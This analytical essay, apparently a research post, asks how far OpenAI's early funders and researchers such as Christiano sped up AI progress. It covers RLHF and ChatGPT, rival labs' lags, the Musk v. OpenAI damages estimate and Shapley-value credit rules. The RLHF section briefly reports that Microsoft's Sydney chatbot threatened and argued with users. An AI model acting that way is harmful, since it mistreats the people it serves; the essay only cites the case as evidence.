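| Leader closes for good | 4 months | 4 months | Almost none |

When a grant goes to the leading lab, a close rival limits how much the grant speeds up the field but doesn't remove the effect. If the rival is four months behind, the nine months of runway from the 2017 grant would speed up the field by only four months, while a gift that saved the leader one week would speed it up by a full week. A lab in second place, however, can lose a year without changing the date of first arrival.

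Real races are less predictable, and the lab in second place sometimes wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also raises total speed, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Helping to found an extra lab could therefore accelerate AI even if the lab only took money from its rivals. These results depend on the paper's assumptions about how firms behave, so they give a reason to doubt the simple rule but don't measure how wrong it is.

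### Rivals that react and chips that run short

The simple rule treats *r* as fixed, but a rival may be only four months behind because the leader's success persuaded its managers to copy the idea. If the leader were a year late, those managers would see the idea a year late too. The right *r* is the time the rival would have needed without the leader's example, which is usually longer than the observed gap. Using this longer time raises the estimated acceleration.

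Shortages of chips and electricity mostly reduce how much of one lab's head start carries over to the whole field. Suppose that in some later year the largest training runs have to wait for power stations that utilities had already scheduled. A field that reaches that point four months early just waits four months longer. But if the early success led companies to order chips and power sooner, the shortage also ends sooner and the field keeps some of the gain.

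### The overhang argument

A delay may also shrink by itself, because chips keep improving while the labs are held up. *Taboo compute overhang* includes a proposed definition, in which the size of a compute overhang is how far labs could enlarge their biggest training runs at short notice. A lab that starts two years late can buy better chips and skip some of the intermediate steps. If it recovers a share *c* of the lost time, then at a later milestone

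remaining delay = (1 − *c*) × original delay

If the field makes up half of a four-month delay by the later milestone (*c* = 0.5), two months of delay remain. If *c* is 1, the early money changed when people first saw the technology but had no effect on when it became dangerous.

Some people go further and argue that delay does harm, because progress would then catch up abruptly. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower and safer final stage, with less of a hardware overhang. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts this with his plans to expand chip production, which would add to the hardware supply he was worried about.

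The main objection is that the delay would also slow progress in chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in 2023 about proposals to pause large training runs, points out that a pause reduces demand for hardware, research, engineering tools and staff. Fewer people would enter the field and manufacturers would invest less, so the labs could not fully catch up afterwards.

One commenter replied that the first run after a three-year pause could be about 32,000 times larger. The estimate assumed three new generations of Nvidia cards, each four times better than the last, which would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. The commenter added another factor of 64 for better algorithms and a factor of 8 for larger budgets. But Nvidia's generations have come a little over two years apart, so a three-year pause would span about one and a half of them, for a hardware factor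 of 8. If algorithms also improved by a factor of 8, the total would be 512, which is still a very large jump. Even that figure assumes that budgets would grow and chips would improve on schedule while the chipmakers' most ambitious customers were idle.

The commenter fairly pointed out that video games funded Nvidia's chips long before language models did. That makes the overhang argument stronger for the time of the OpenAI grant than for today. In 2018 hardware would have kept improving whatever happened to OpenAI, but after ChatGPT the labs became a main reason to build more chips. Nobody has measured *c* for either period.

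### Fifty-three minutes or four days

In the discussion of Remmelt's post about the labs' early funding, a critic of the 2017 grant suggested that the grant could be harmful even if it contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the race. Another participant replied that 0.001% more speed would be an amazingly good trade if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but that the exact numbers mattered a lot and the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. The critic liked the argument and wasn't sure which trade to accept. The critic instinctively felt that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the 5% shift would do good, but was open to changing their mind.

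Over ten years, a speed-up of 0.001% is about 53 minutes and one of 0.1% is about 3.7 days. The second figure is modest, since the speed-up would be 7.5% if the field had gained all nine months of the grant's runway.

Whether the trade is good depends on what else is lost with each day of speed-up. Suppose OpenAI averaged 200 researchers over the ten years and 1,000 people elsewhere worked on safety. Moving 5% of OpenAI's researchers to safety would add 100 years of work, while a speed-up of 3.7 days would lose the people elsewhere about 10 years of work in total. With these invented numbers, the gain and the loss would be equal at a speed-up of 1%, or 36.5 days. This calculation leaves out the time that governments would lose, and it assumes that safety work inside OpenAI is as useful as work outside and doesn't speed the lab up.

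### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The most detailed public argument about acceleration concerns that last assumption. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model favour the kind they preferred. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step in alignment research, which Karnofsky wanted OpenAI to do more of. OpenAI later used RLHF to build ChatGPT.

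In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. Christiano objected that people could say the same of GPT-3, Microsoft's money, Google's decisions and much else, and that the claims would add up to far more than the investment they were meant to explain. He later found a flaw in this objection, which is that the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate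 causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing after Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the remaining gap comes from Habryka's assumption that each dollar that followed ChatGPT would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of the money would go straight into AGI research. If progress rose in proportion to money, 2–5% more money for a year would save between 7 and 18 days. His multiplier raises that to between 3 and 13 weeks. He said the multiplier was a guess, and he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than this.

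The release dates allow a rough check. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks later. Christiano thought that GPT-4 would probably have got people's attention if ChatGPT hadn't. If so, skipping ChatGPT would have delayed the rush of investment by at most 15 weeks, and labs that already had money would have kept working in the meantime. For Habryka's range to be right, skipping ChatGPT would have to delay AGI by more than half of those weeks, or all of them. Christiano's range looks more likely for the release itself.

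RLHF as a whole could have mattered more, since OpenAI also used it for GPT-4. Christiano thought ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the free, simple chat page was what impressed people. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which became notorious for threatening and arguing with users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called the result economically unviable. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. Sydney can't settle how much RLHF mattered, because it is only one product and its training method is a guess.

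They also disagreed about replacement. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka wanted to see RLHF at a lab with no connection to Christiano, and said the only lab besides OpenAI to have set it up was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Looking for an unconnected lab is a sensible way to measure *r*. Habryka weakened his case by putting the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, and the longer gap would have been better evidence that rivals were slow.

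*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against the idea that capabilities work does little harm if others would soon have done it anyway. Christiano accepted part of this. When a commenter said that inevitable work must have had no net effect, he replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. If each of 26 steps depends on the one before, a lab that is two weeks ahead of its nearest rival on every step can save the field a year.

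Conjecture also rejects Christiano's second defence, the overhang argument. He thought people who avoided RLHF would underestimate AI for longer and then face faster change, which would offset most of the benefits of the delay. But if ChatGPT brought AGI forward by only a few weeks, avoiding RLHF would not have delayed it much.

### Scaling and GPT-3

In 2025 Remmelt made the larger claim that Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic had already accelerated AI while at OpenAI, mainly by making language models bigger. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, from which every other lab could learn that larger models would get predictably better.

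Remmelt relied heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people called a few dozen chips large-scale. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), adds that no one would have been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without knowing how models scale, though he concedes that the counterfactual is unknown.

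Christiano had partly answered this argument two years earlier, in the same discussion of RLHF. He noted that Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers with large amounts of text had nothing to do with alignment either. The ingredients of GPT-3 were therefore available without the future founders of Anthropic, though someone still had to decide to spend the money. Christiano also thought the case for harm was stronger for safety-minded people's involvement in training language models than for RLHF.

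An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied to Remmelt that many of his factual claims were wrong and that Hao was unreliable on Anthropic, but didn't go into detail. Another commenter agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly accelerated AI with no direct benefit to safety. He still thought releasing it earlier was better, because language models would have improved much more suddenly if companies had first scaled them up on later chips. Remmelt answered that the race had also increased investment in those chips, and admitted that he didn't know how to model the result.

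### How far behind the rivals were

*Scaling hypothesis*, an essay on the research behind GPT-3, describes GPT-3 as more than ten times larger than any neural network trained before it. If the largest training budgets triple every year, as the commenter on overhang believed they had, a tenfold lead takes about two years to close. DeepMind closed it with a single model, Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3. DeepMind's paper dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but DeepMind kept the model private for another year.

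Hao's account suggests that DeepMind wasn't working independently, so seven months may not be a good estimate of *r*. Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI in 2019 with a memo arguing for large language models, and the lab then decided to spend more on them because of GPT-3. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged colleagues at Google to pool their computing for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. So researchers reacted to GPT-3 within months, while the executives who controlled the largest budgets waited more than two years.

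ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and other companies responded quickly. Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI labs that April. Meta put far more of its resources into language models, and Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large ones. Their response is the best evidence that a first success can speed up everyone else.

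However, other labs also had the technology. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and henryaj notes that Anthropic had given some outsiders a private preview of Claude before ChatGPT came out, so *r* was close to zero for a working chatbot. OpenAI was the first to let everybody use one. Google and Anthropic had both held theirs back, and it's unclear how long they would have waited.

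GPT-4 gave OpenAI a longer lead. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, nine months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after a year. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its real lead was probably more than a year.

Gaps have shortened since then. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. In spring 2026, outside estimates put even xAI, Elon Musk's company, only three to seven months behind the leaders. If labs worked independently, gaps this short would mean that delaying one lab by a year should delay the field by a few months at most. But labs hire one another's researchers and copy one another's results, which shortens the gaps. One commenter said that many people had been tinkering with methods like o1's, but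 that it took OpenAI's demonstration to get everyone to pour resources into them. Without o1, DeepSeek might have needed much more than another four months to release its model.

### Why the guesses differ so much

People have also guessed at the effect of whole labs. Remmelt thought that OpenAI's existence had led to a product like ChatGPT at least a few years earlier. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history in which nobody took AGI seriously and the public discovered language models in 2025, more than two years later than it actually did. Its author warns against building an argument on fiction. In 2023 a commenter guessed that nine months of competition from Anthropic had shortened AI timelines by three to five months. Another later thought that stopping OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together might lengthen them by five to ten years.

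| What the guess removes | Who made it | Time gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka, in reply | 8–16 weeks |
| Anthropic's competition over nine months | A commenter in 2023 | 3–5 months |
| Staff with effective altruist motives at OpenAI | Greenblatt | 6 months to 3 years |
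| OpenAI | Remmelt | At least a few years |
| The three leading labs, from now on | Another commenter | 5–10 years |

These are all guesses without full calculations, and Remmelt was estimating the arrival date of a chatbot while Christiano was estimating that of AGI. But they contradict one another less than they seem to, because the estimated speedup grows roughly with how much each person imagines removing, from one researcher's work to all three leading labs. Anyone who cites Remmelt's few years against the 2017 grant has to show that OpenAI would not have existed without it. Christiano's few days, if cited in the grant's defence, is a figure for only one employee.

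### Why a faster trend doesn't identify its cause

A measured rise in the pace of AI progress can't replace these guesses, because it doesn't show what caused the rise. Suppose AI systems' scores on a test rise by 10 points a year until the end of 2022 and by 15 points a year after that. ChatGPT came out just before the change, but better chips, new training methods and extra researchers could each have produced the same scores. ChatGPT may have contributed to some of these, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

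A head start may not change the pace of progress. If a grant brings every later model forward by four months, scores are 3.3 points higher on any given date but still rise by 10 points a year. A critic or defender of the grant who looked only for a faster rise would miss this acceleration and could wrongly conclude that the grant had done nothing.

The field as a whole has no comparison group either, because Google, Meta and the Chinese companies all saw ChatGPT and changed their plans. The closest substitute would be records from before November 2022 of what those companies intended to spend. If Google's 2023 budget already included a large increase in computing for language models, that increase can't be attributed to ChatGPT.

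## How a court handled an estimate of one donor's share of OpenAI

Most guesses about the effect of OpenAI's early funders come from forum posts and interviews, where nobody has to show a calculation. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, had to defend his estimate under oath. He concluded that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75% of the value of OpenAI's non-profit. Musk had given it about $38 million.

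Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, arguing that his co-founders had used gifts meant for a charity to build a business that made them and their investors rich. In January 2026 he asked for the gains Wazzan had traced to his contributions. These were $65.50–109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30–25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The trial of the century* (2026). The top of the OpenAI range is about 2,900 times what Musk gave.

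### From $38 million to $65 billion

The lowest figure is easy to reproduce. Wazzan used OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion from the previous autumn, as Rocket Drew reported in The Information. The non-profit owned about 26.2% of the for-profit company, and Wazzan attributed at least half of the non-profit's value to Musk:

$500 billion × 26.2% × 50% = $65.5 billion

Using 75% gives $98 billion, so the $109.4 billion figure probably rests on a higher value for the stake. The 50 to 75% range applies only to the non-profit's part of the company, though some reports describe it as Musk's share of OpenAI's success. It is equivalent to 13 to 20% of the whole company.

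Wazzan considered four factors to reach his range. Much of what is public about them comes from *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6*, which OpenAI and Microsoft filed in February 2026. The companies wanted to keep the estimate out of the trial, and they chose which parts of his testimony to quote.

One factor was Musk's share of the donations made before he left the board in 2018. Musk put this at 60% of the early seed funding in a court filing, according to Firstpost's *Musk seeks up to $134 bn from OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged gains* (2026). He gave only 28% of all the cash OpenAI ever received from donors. Wazzan justified the 2018 cutoff by arguing that seed money mattered more than money given once the lab had established itself. When OpenAI's lawyers asked when the lab had become established, he called it "sort of a continuum". Some of the later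 donations kept OpenAI going after Musk stopped giving, so it is hard to see why they should count for much less.

Wazzan also used a 2017 table that showed who would own how much of a proposed for-profit company. Musk's lawyers described it as a proposal by Brockman and Sutskever, and so as evidence of what his co-founders thought he was worth. But the founders never agreed on it, and Musk's proposed stake depended on his investing another $100 million and becoming much more involved, neither of which he did. The others would have received smaller stakes partly because they were putting in less new money, so the table is poor evidence of what anyone had contributed by then.

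The third factor was Musk's stake in xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. Wazzan observed that Musk tends to own a large share of companies he helps to found. He listed Musk's stakes in five of them but used only the largest, the one in xAI. Musk's lawyers reasonably said that an AI start-up was a better comparison than a car company such as Tesla. But Wazzan didn't know how much Musk had invested in xAI or whether Musk had an executive job there, so he could hardly tell whether the stake reflected contributions similar to those Musk made to OpenAI.

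The last factor was Musk's non-financial help. He had lent OpenAI his name as co-chairman, given it his time and recruited leading scientists, according to the complaint quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan*. This help may well have been worth more than his donations, since the recruits included Sutskever. But Wazzan couldn't judge whether Sutskever's work or Musk's recruitment of him was worth more to OpenAI. Wazzan also credited Musk with recruiting another researcher, Durk Kingma, then admitted at his deposition that he didn't know who Kingma was.

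### "Without Elon Musk, there'd be no OpenAI"

Musk's lead trial lawyer made this larger claim when he filed for the money, according to Fintool's *Musk Demands Up to $134 Billion From OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026). He supported it by saying that Musk had provided most of the seed funding, lent his reputation and taught the others about scaling a business, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News, *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026). Musk repeated the claim when he testified.

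If the lawyer's claim is true, Musk's counterfactual impact was 100% of OpenAI's value, well above Wazzan's range. If a weaker OpenAI would have existed without him, his impact was the difference in value between that lab and the actual one. Wazzan didn't estimate that difference, so his range neither supports nor refutes the lawyer's claim.

The claim is most plausible for 2015, when Musk promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, and much weaker for the years after he left. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said he declared when he quit that the lab would fail without him. It also pointed out that he had nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't fail, but this shows only that it could survive without Musk after 2018, when it already had the staff and reputation he had helped it acquire.

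Musk's own view in 2018 is hard to reconcile with the estimate. "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough," he wrote to his co-founders, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). He thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to compete with Google. His donations over a year and a half came to less than 2% of even $2 billion.

Somebody had to persuade Microsoft to provide the billions it invested. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company were very skeptical of the claims about AI when it decided to invest. Musk had left OpenAI's board by then. Overcoming that skepticism was presumably worth a great deal to the non-profit, but Wazzan didn't put a value on what Altman or anyone else did.

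### What OpenAI's lawyers attacked

In the most damaging exchange at Wazzan's deposition, OpenAI's lawyers asked how much of the 50 to 75% came from donations. "All of it," Wazzan said. They asked whether none of it came from the donor's other help, and he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it. I haven't parsed it out." Later he called the other help very valuable but still couldn't say how much of the range it explained.

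The expert also hadn't stated any weights for the four factors, so another economist with the same evidence could not repeat the calculation. Suppose the four factors had pointed to shares of 60%, 50%, 50% and 20%. Equal weights would give 45%, while a 70% weight on the first factor and 10% on each of the others would give 54%. A reader who knows only that the expert "considered" all four can't tell why he ended up above 50%.

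OpenAI also criticized Wazzan for not estimating the separate contributions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors and the employees. He said these "would reside in the piece that's left over", which is 25 to 50%. Someone who used the same method to estimate Sutskever's share first might give him half and leave Musk with whatever remained.

The objection that matters most for acceleration is that Wazzan ignored causation by assuming that the gains came from the wrong Musk alleged, without asking how much OpenAI and Microsoft would have gained anyway. OpenAI's lawyers also said he had counted some gains twice, because he calculated the non-profit's gain and then added 26.2% of the value of Microsoft's stake before applying Musk's percentage.

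Musk's lawyers answered that Wazzan had used accepted principles of finance, that his four factors reinforced one another and that his comparison of donations accounted for the other donors. They pointed out that OpenAI's experts had offered no better way to value non-monetary help. Such help is hard to value, but the lack of a better method doesn't make Wazzan's accurate.

### Out of the air

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments about the estimate on 13 March 2026. She said she didn't find Wazzan particularly persuasive and that a jury would understand he was "pulling these numbers out of the air". When Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50 to 75% figure, she interjected "or 2%", according to The Information.

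Even her 2% would have been worth $2.6 billion at the $500 billion valuation, about 69 times Musk's donations. The size of the award therefore depended as much on OpenAI's valuation as on Wazzan's view of Musk's contribution.

The judge still said she would let Musk's damages expert testify. Without him, she said, "this trial is done", because Musk would have no evidence of damages (PYMNTS, *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*, citing the Financial Times). She had been stricter in 2022, when she excluded an economist's estimate in a case against Apple, partly because it used a few cherry-picked data points. OpenAI's lawyers had cited that decision.

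The judge issued her written ruling on 25 March in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She explained that she had to decide whether Wazzan's method was unreliable in the context of the dispute, not whether she agreed with him. He had described each factor and drawn on financial literature and his experience of funding start-ups. She thought the lack of an accepted method was understandable because the facts were unusual and young technology companies are hard to value. If he had cherry-picked his factors, the jury could give his testimony less weight.

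Gonzalez Rogers also rejected the complaint that the expert hadn't compared Musk with other contributors, citing passages of his report. OpenAI's lawyers had quoted the expert admitting that he never worked out the others' shares. The ruling and his admission are compatible if he compared Musk's donations with the total but never valued the other people's work.

The judge ruled that a damages expert can assume the defendants are liable and leave other witnesses to prove what caused the gains, and that possible double counting could be dealt with after the trial. These are sensible ways to organise a trial, but they mean that she admitted the estimate without deciding whether Musk's money caused OpenAI's success.

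In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk also wanted to call, from testifying about other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Russell had cited the numbers but didn't adopt them as his own, and an expert can't simply repeat what others have said. Wazzan's percentages may be no more certain, but they were his own, and OpenAI could cross-examine him about them.

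### A verdict about dates

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial in two. A jury would advise her on whether the defendants were liable, and she alone would then decide what they owed, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Musk's request changed before the trial. In April, OpenAI accused him of a "legal ambush" over new demands (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026). By May he was asking for up to $150 billion to go to the non-profit (NPR, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). That made his personal share less important, since a charity recovering its own assets doesn't need to know which donor was responsible for them.

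On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict at once. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict form shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not have to decide whether Musk was responsible for 75% of the non-profit's value, 2% or none.

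Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI filed a notice of appeal there in July 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If Musk appeals and wins, a court may still have to examine Wazzan's estimate properly.

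The case did not establish whether Musk created most of OpenAI's value. The deposition is more informative than either ruling because it shows how little calculation went into the percentages.

### Applying the same rate to Open Philanthropy

One way to test a rule for giving credit is to apply it to somebody else. Nobody did this in court, and the figures here are only an illustration. If $38 million earns 50 to 75% of the non-profit's value, the same rate per dollar gives Open Philanthropy's $30 million

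50% × 30 ÷ 38 = 39% to 75% × 30 ÷ 38 = 59%

Together, the two donors would be responsible for 89 to 134% of the value. The low figure would leave 11% for Hoffman, the other donors, Altman, Sutskever and everyone else who worked at OpenAI, and the high figure is more than the total value. The grant would have earned Open Philanthropy $52–86 billion.

Wazzan could reply that most of the grant came too late to count as seed money. Only the first $10 million was due before Musk left the board. He could also say that dividing his percentage by $38 million is unfair, because the percentage also covers Musk's recruiting and reputation. He never separated the money from those other contributions, so any split between them would be made up.

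| Assumption | Musk | Open Philanthropy | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $30 million counts at Musk's rate | 50–75% | 39–59% | 89–134% |
| Only the first $10 million counts | 50–75% | 13–20% | 63–95% |
| All $30 million counts, but half of Musk's share was for non-monetary help | 50–75% | 20–30% | 70–105% |

The lower two rows are more favorable to Wazzan, and most of their ranges stay below 100%. They still leave little credit for the researchers, and they give Open Philanthropy none for Karnofsky's time on the board, although Musk gets credit for similar help.

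The test shows that Wazzan's rate can't be a general rule for what a dollar of early money achieved. It doesn't prove that his figure for Musk is too high, since Musk may have contributed far more per dollar than Open Philanthropy did. But that argument needs evidence about the two donors' other help, which is the part of the estimate that Wazzan never worked out.

### Profits from a wrong and the effect of a gift

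Suppose a charity's treasurer secretly takes $1,000 of its money and buys shares that rise to $50,000. A court can usually make her hand over the whole $50,000, even if she would otherwise have bought the same shares with her own money. The charity's money made no difference to how many shares she bought, but she has no right to keep a profit made with it.

Musk sought a similar attribution through disgorgement, a legal remedy that takes away the net profit attributable to a wrong. A court applying it imagines that the defendants used the money they received properly, so Musk still gives his $38 million, recruits Sutskever and lends his name. Estimating the counterfactual impact of a donation instead requires imagining that OpenAI never received the money.

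Musk's lawyers also compared him to an early investor who makes many times what he put in, according to Business Recorder's *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft in 'wrongful gains'* (2026). But an investor's profit doesn't measure what the money changed. Suppose Clara buys a tenth of a start-up for $1 million, and the company later sells for $500 million without having issued more shares. She receives $50 million, even if another investor would have bought the same stake at the same price had she not.

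Early investors get large stakes because young companies often fail and few people want to fund them. A large stake is therefore some evidence that an investor was hard to replace, but the evidence is weak because the stake also reflects risk, good timing and hard bargaining.

### Dollars and months

Even a perfect estimate of Musk's share of OpenAI's value would not show how much he sped up AI, because the estimate rises with OpenAI's valuation while what he did between 2015 and 2018 stays the same. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. Using that valuation in Wazzan's formula would raise the lowest figure from $65.5 billion to about $112 billion, if the non-profit still owned the same share.

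A company's value can also change independently of its effect on the pace of AI. If OpenAI won customers who would otherwise have paid Google for an equally good chatbot, its value rose, but no new capability arrived sooner. A lab that published all its discoveries could save its rivals months of work and earn nothing from it.

The percentage cannot be converted directly into time. Suppose that OpenAI's existence brought some level of AI forward by 12 months, and that Musk deserves credit for half of OpenAI's value. Half of 12 months is six, but removing him would cause a six-month delay only by coincidence. If OpenAI could not have started without him, the delay would be the full 12 months. If another donor would have stepped in within a few weeks, it might be only a few weeks.

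## Dividing credit and blame among several funders

If OpenAI needed funding from each of Musk, Hoffman and Good Ventures to stay open, each funder's counterfactual impact is everything OpenAI went on to do. The three impacts can add up to 300% of that without contradiction because each comes from a separate comparison. Several comparisons can cover the same result, so the impacts aren't shares of the credit or blame.

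Funders' counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than their joint effect. Suppose two funders each give a lab enough money to bring AI forward by six months, and the two gifts together speed it up no more than one would. If either funder withdrew, AI would still arrive six months early, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Philosophers call such a result *overdetermined* because each contribution was enough to bring it about.

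| How the two gifts combine | First funder's impact | Second funder's impact | Sum | Actual acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab needs both | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Each gift buys three months by itself | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The sum is right in the last row because neither gift affects what the other achieves. Early gifts are rarely independent, because donors to the same lab pay for the same staff and computers.

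### The Shapley value

People who want shares that add up to the whole often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the funders join a project one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for whatever they add on arrival. A funder's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

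Here *n* is the number of funders, S is a group of them (a *coalition*), |S| is its size, and v(S) is what it would have achieved alone. The sum runs over every coalition that doesn't include funder *i*. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S have arrived before *i*.

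Only this formula meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two funders who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player:** a funder who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same funders take part in two projects, a funder's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares in each.

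The null-player condition doesn't follow from the other three conditions, contrary to what the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in *Shapley values*. Dividing everything equally among the funders meets the other three and still rewards a funder who did nothing.

### Three funders and six months

Suppose that funders A, B and C together bring some level of AI forward by six months. One funder's money alone would have achieved nothing, but any two funders' money would have achieved the full six months. Each funder therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other two would have been enough. The Shapley value averages what each funder adds across all six orders in which they could have joined. The second funder to join always raises the total from zero to six months, and the other two add nothing. Each funder is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of two months.

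Suppose the lab needs A, perhaps because only A can supply enough computing, and also needs money from either B or C. Without A there is no acceleration, so A's counterfactual impact is six months. B and C can replace each other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

| Order of arrival | Who completes a working pair |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
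| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets credit for the six months in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is four months. B and C get one month each. The Shapley value gives both B and C some credit, although the outcome needed only one of them, and it gives A less than the whole because A could not have done it alone.

Treating the three funders as one group avoids having to divide credit or blame among them. Without the group, AI would have arrived six months later in both cases, so the group's counterfactual impact is six months.

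### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each party came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the outcome depend on this party. Someone who wasn't a cause at all gets zero. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided it, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If he wins 6–5, everyone who voted for him has a degree of 1.

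When any two of the three funders are enough, A's money becomes decisive only if one other funder drops out, so A's degree is 1/2, as are B's and C's. When the lab needs A and either B or C, A's degree is 1. B becomes decisive only if C drops out, and C only if B does, so each has a degree of 1/2.

| Measure | Any two are enough: A, B, C | A plus B or C: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 0, 0, 0 months | 6, 0, 0 months |
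| Shapley value | 2, 2, 2 months | 4, 1, 1 months |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Impact of the three as one group | 6 months | 6 months |

The degrees add up to 1.5 and 2 instead of 1, so they aren't shares either. Multiplying them by the six months of acceleration would give totals of 9 and 12 months. They do show that B and C were involved, which a counterfactual impact of zero doesn't show.

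The basic formula also leaves out how much each party gave. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights. If a gift of $30 million and a gift of $38 million could each have kept a lab open, the weighted degrees are 30/68 and 38/68, or 44% and 56%, instead of 50% each.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares his approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. A, B and C all pass in both cases, because each belongs to a pair that would have been enough together but not without that funder. A critic who only wants to establish that a funder contributed can use this test, but it doesn't measure how many months of acceleration to attribute to each one.

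### Sempere and Manheim on cooperation

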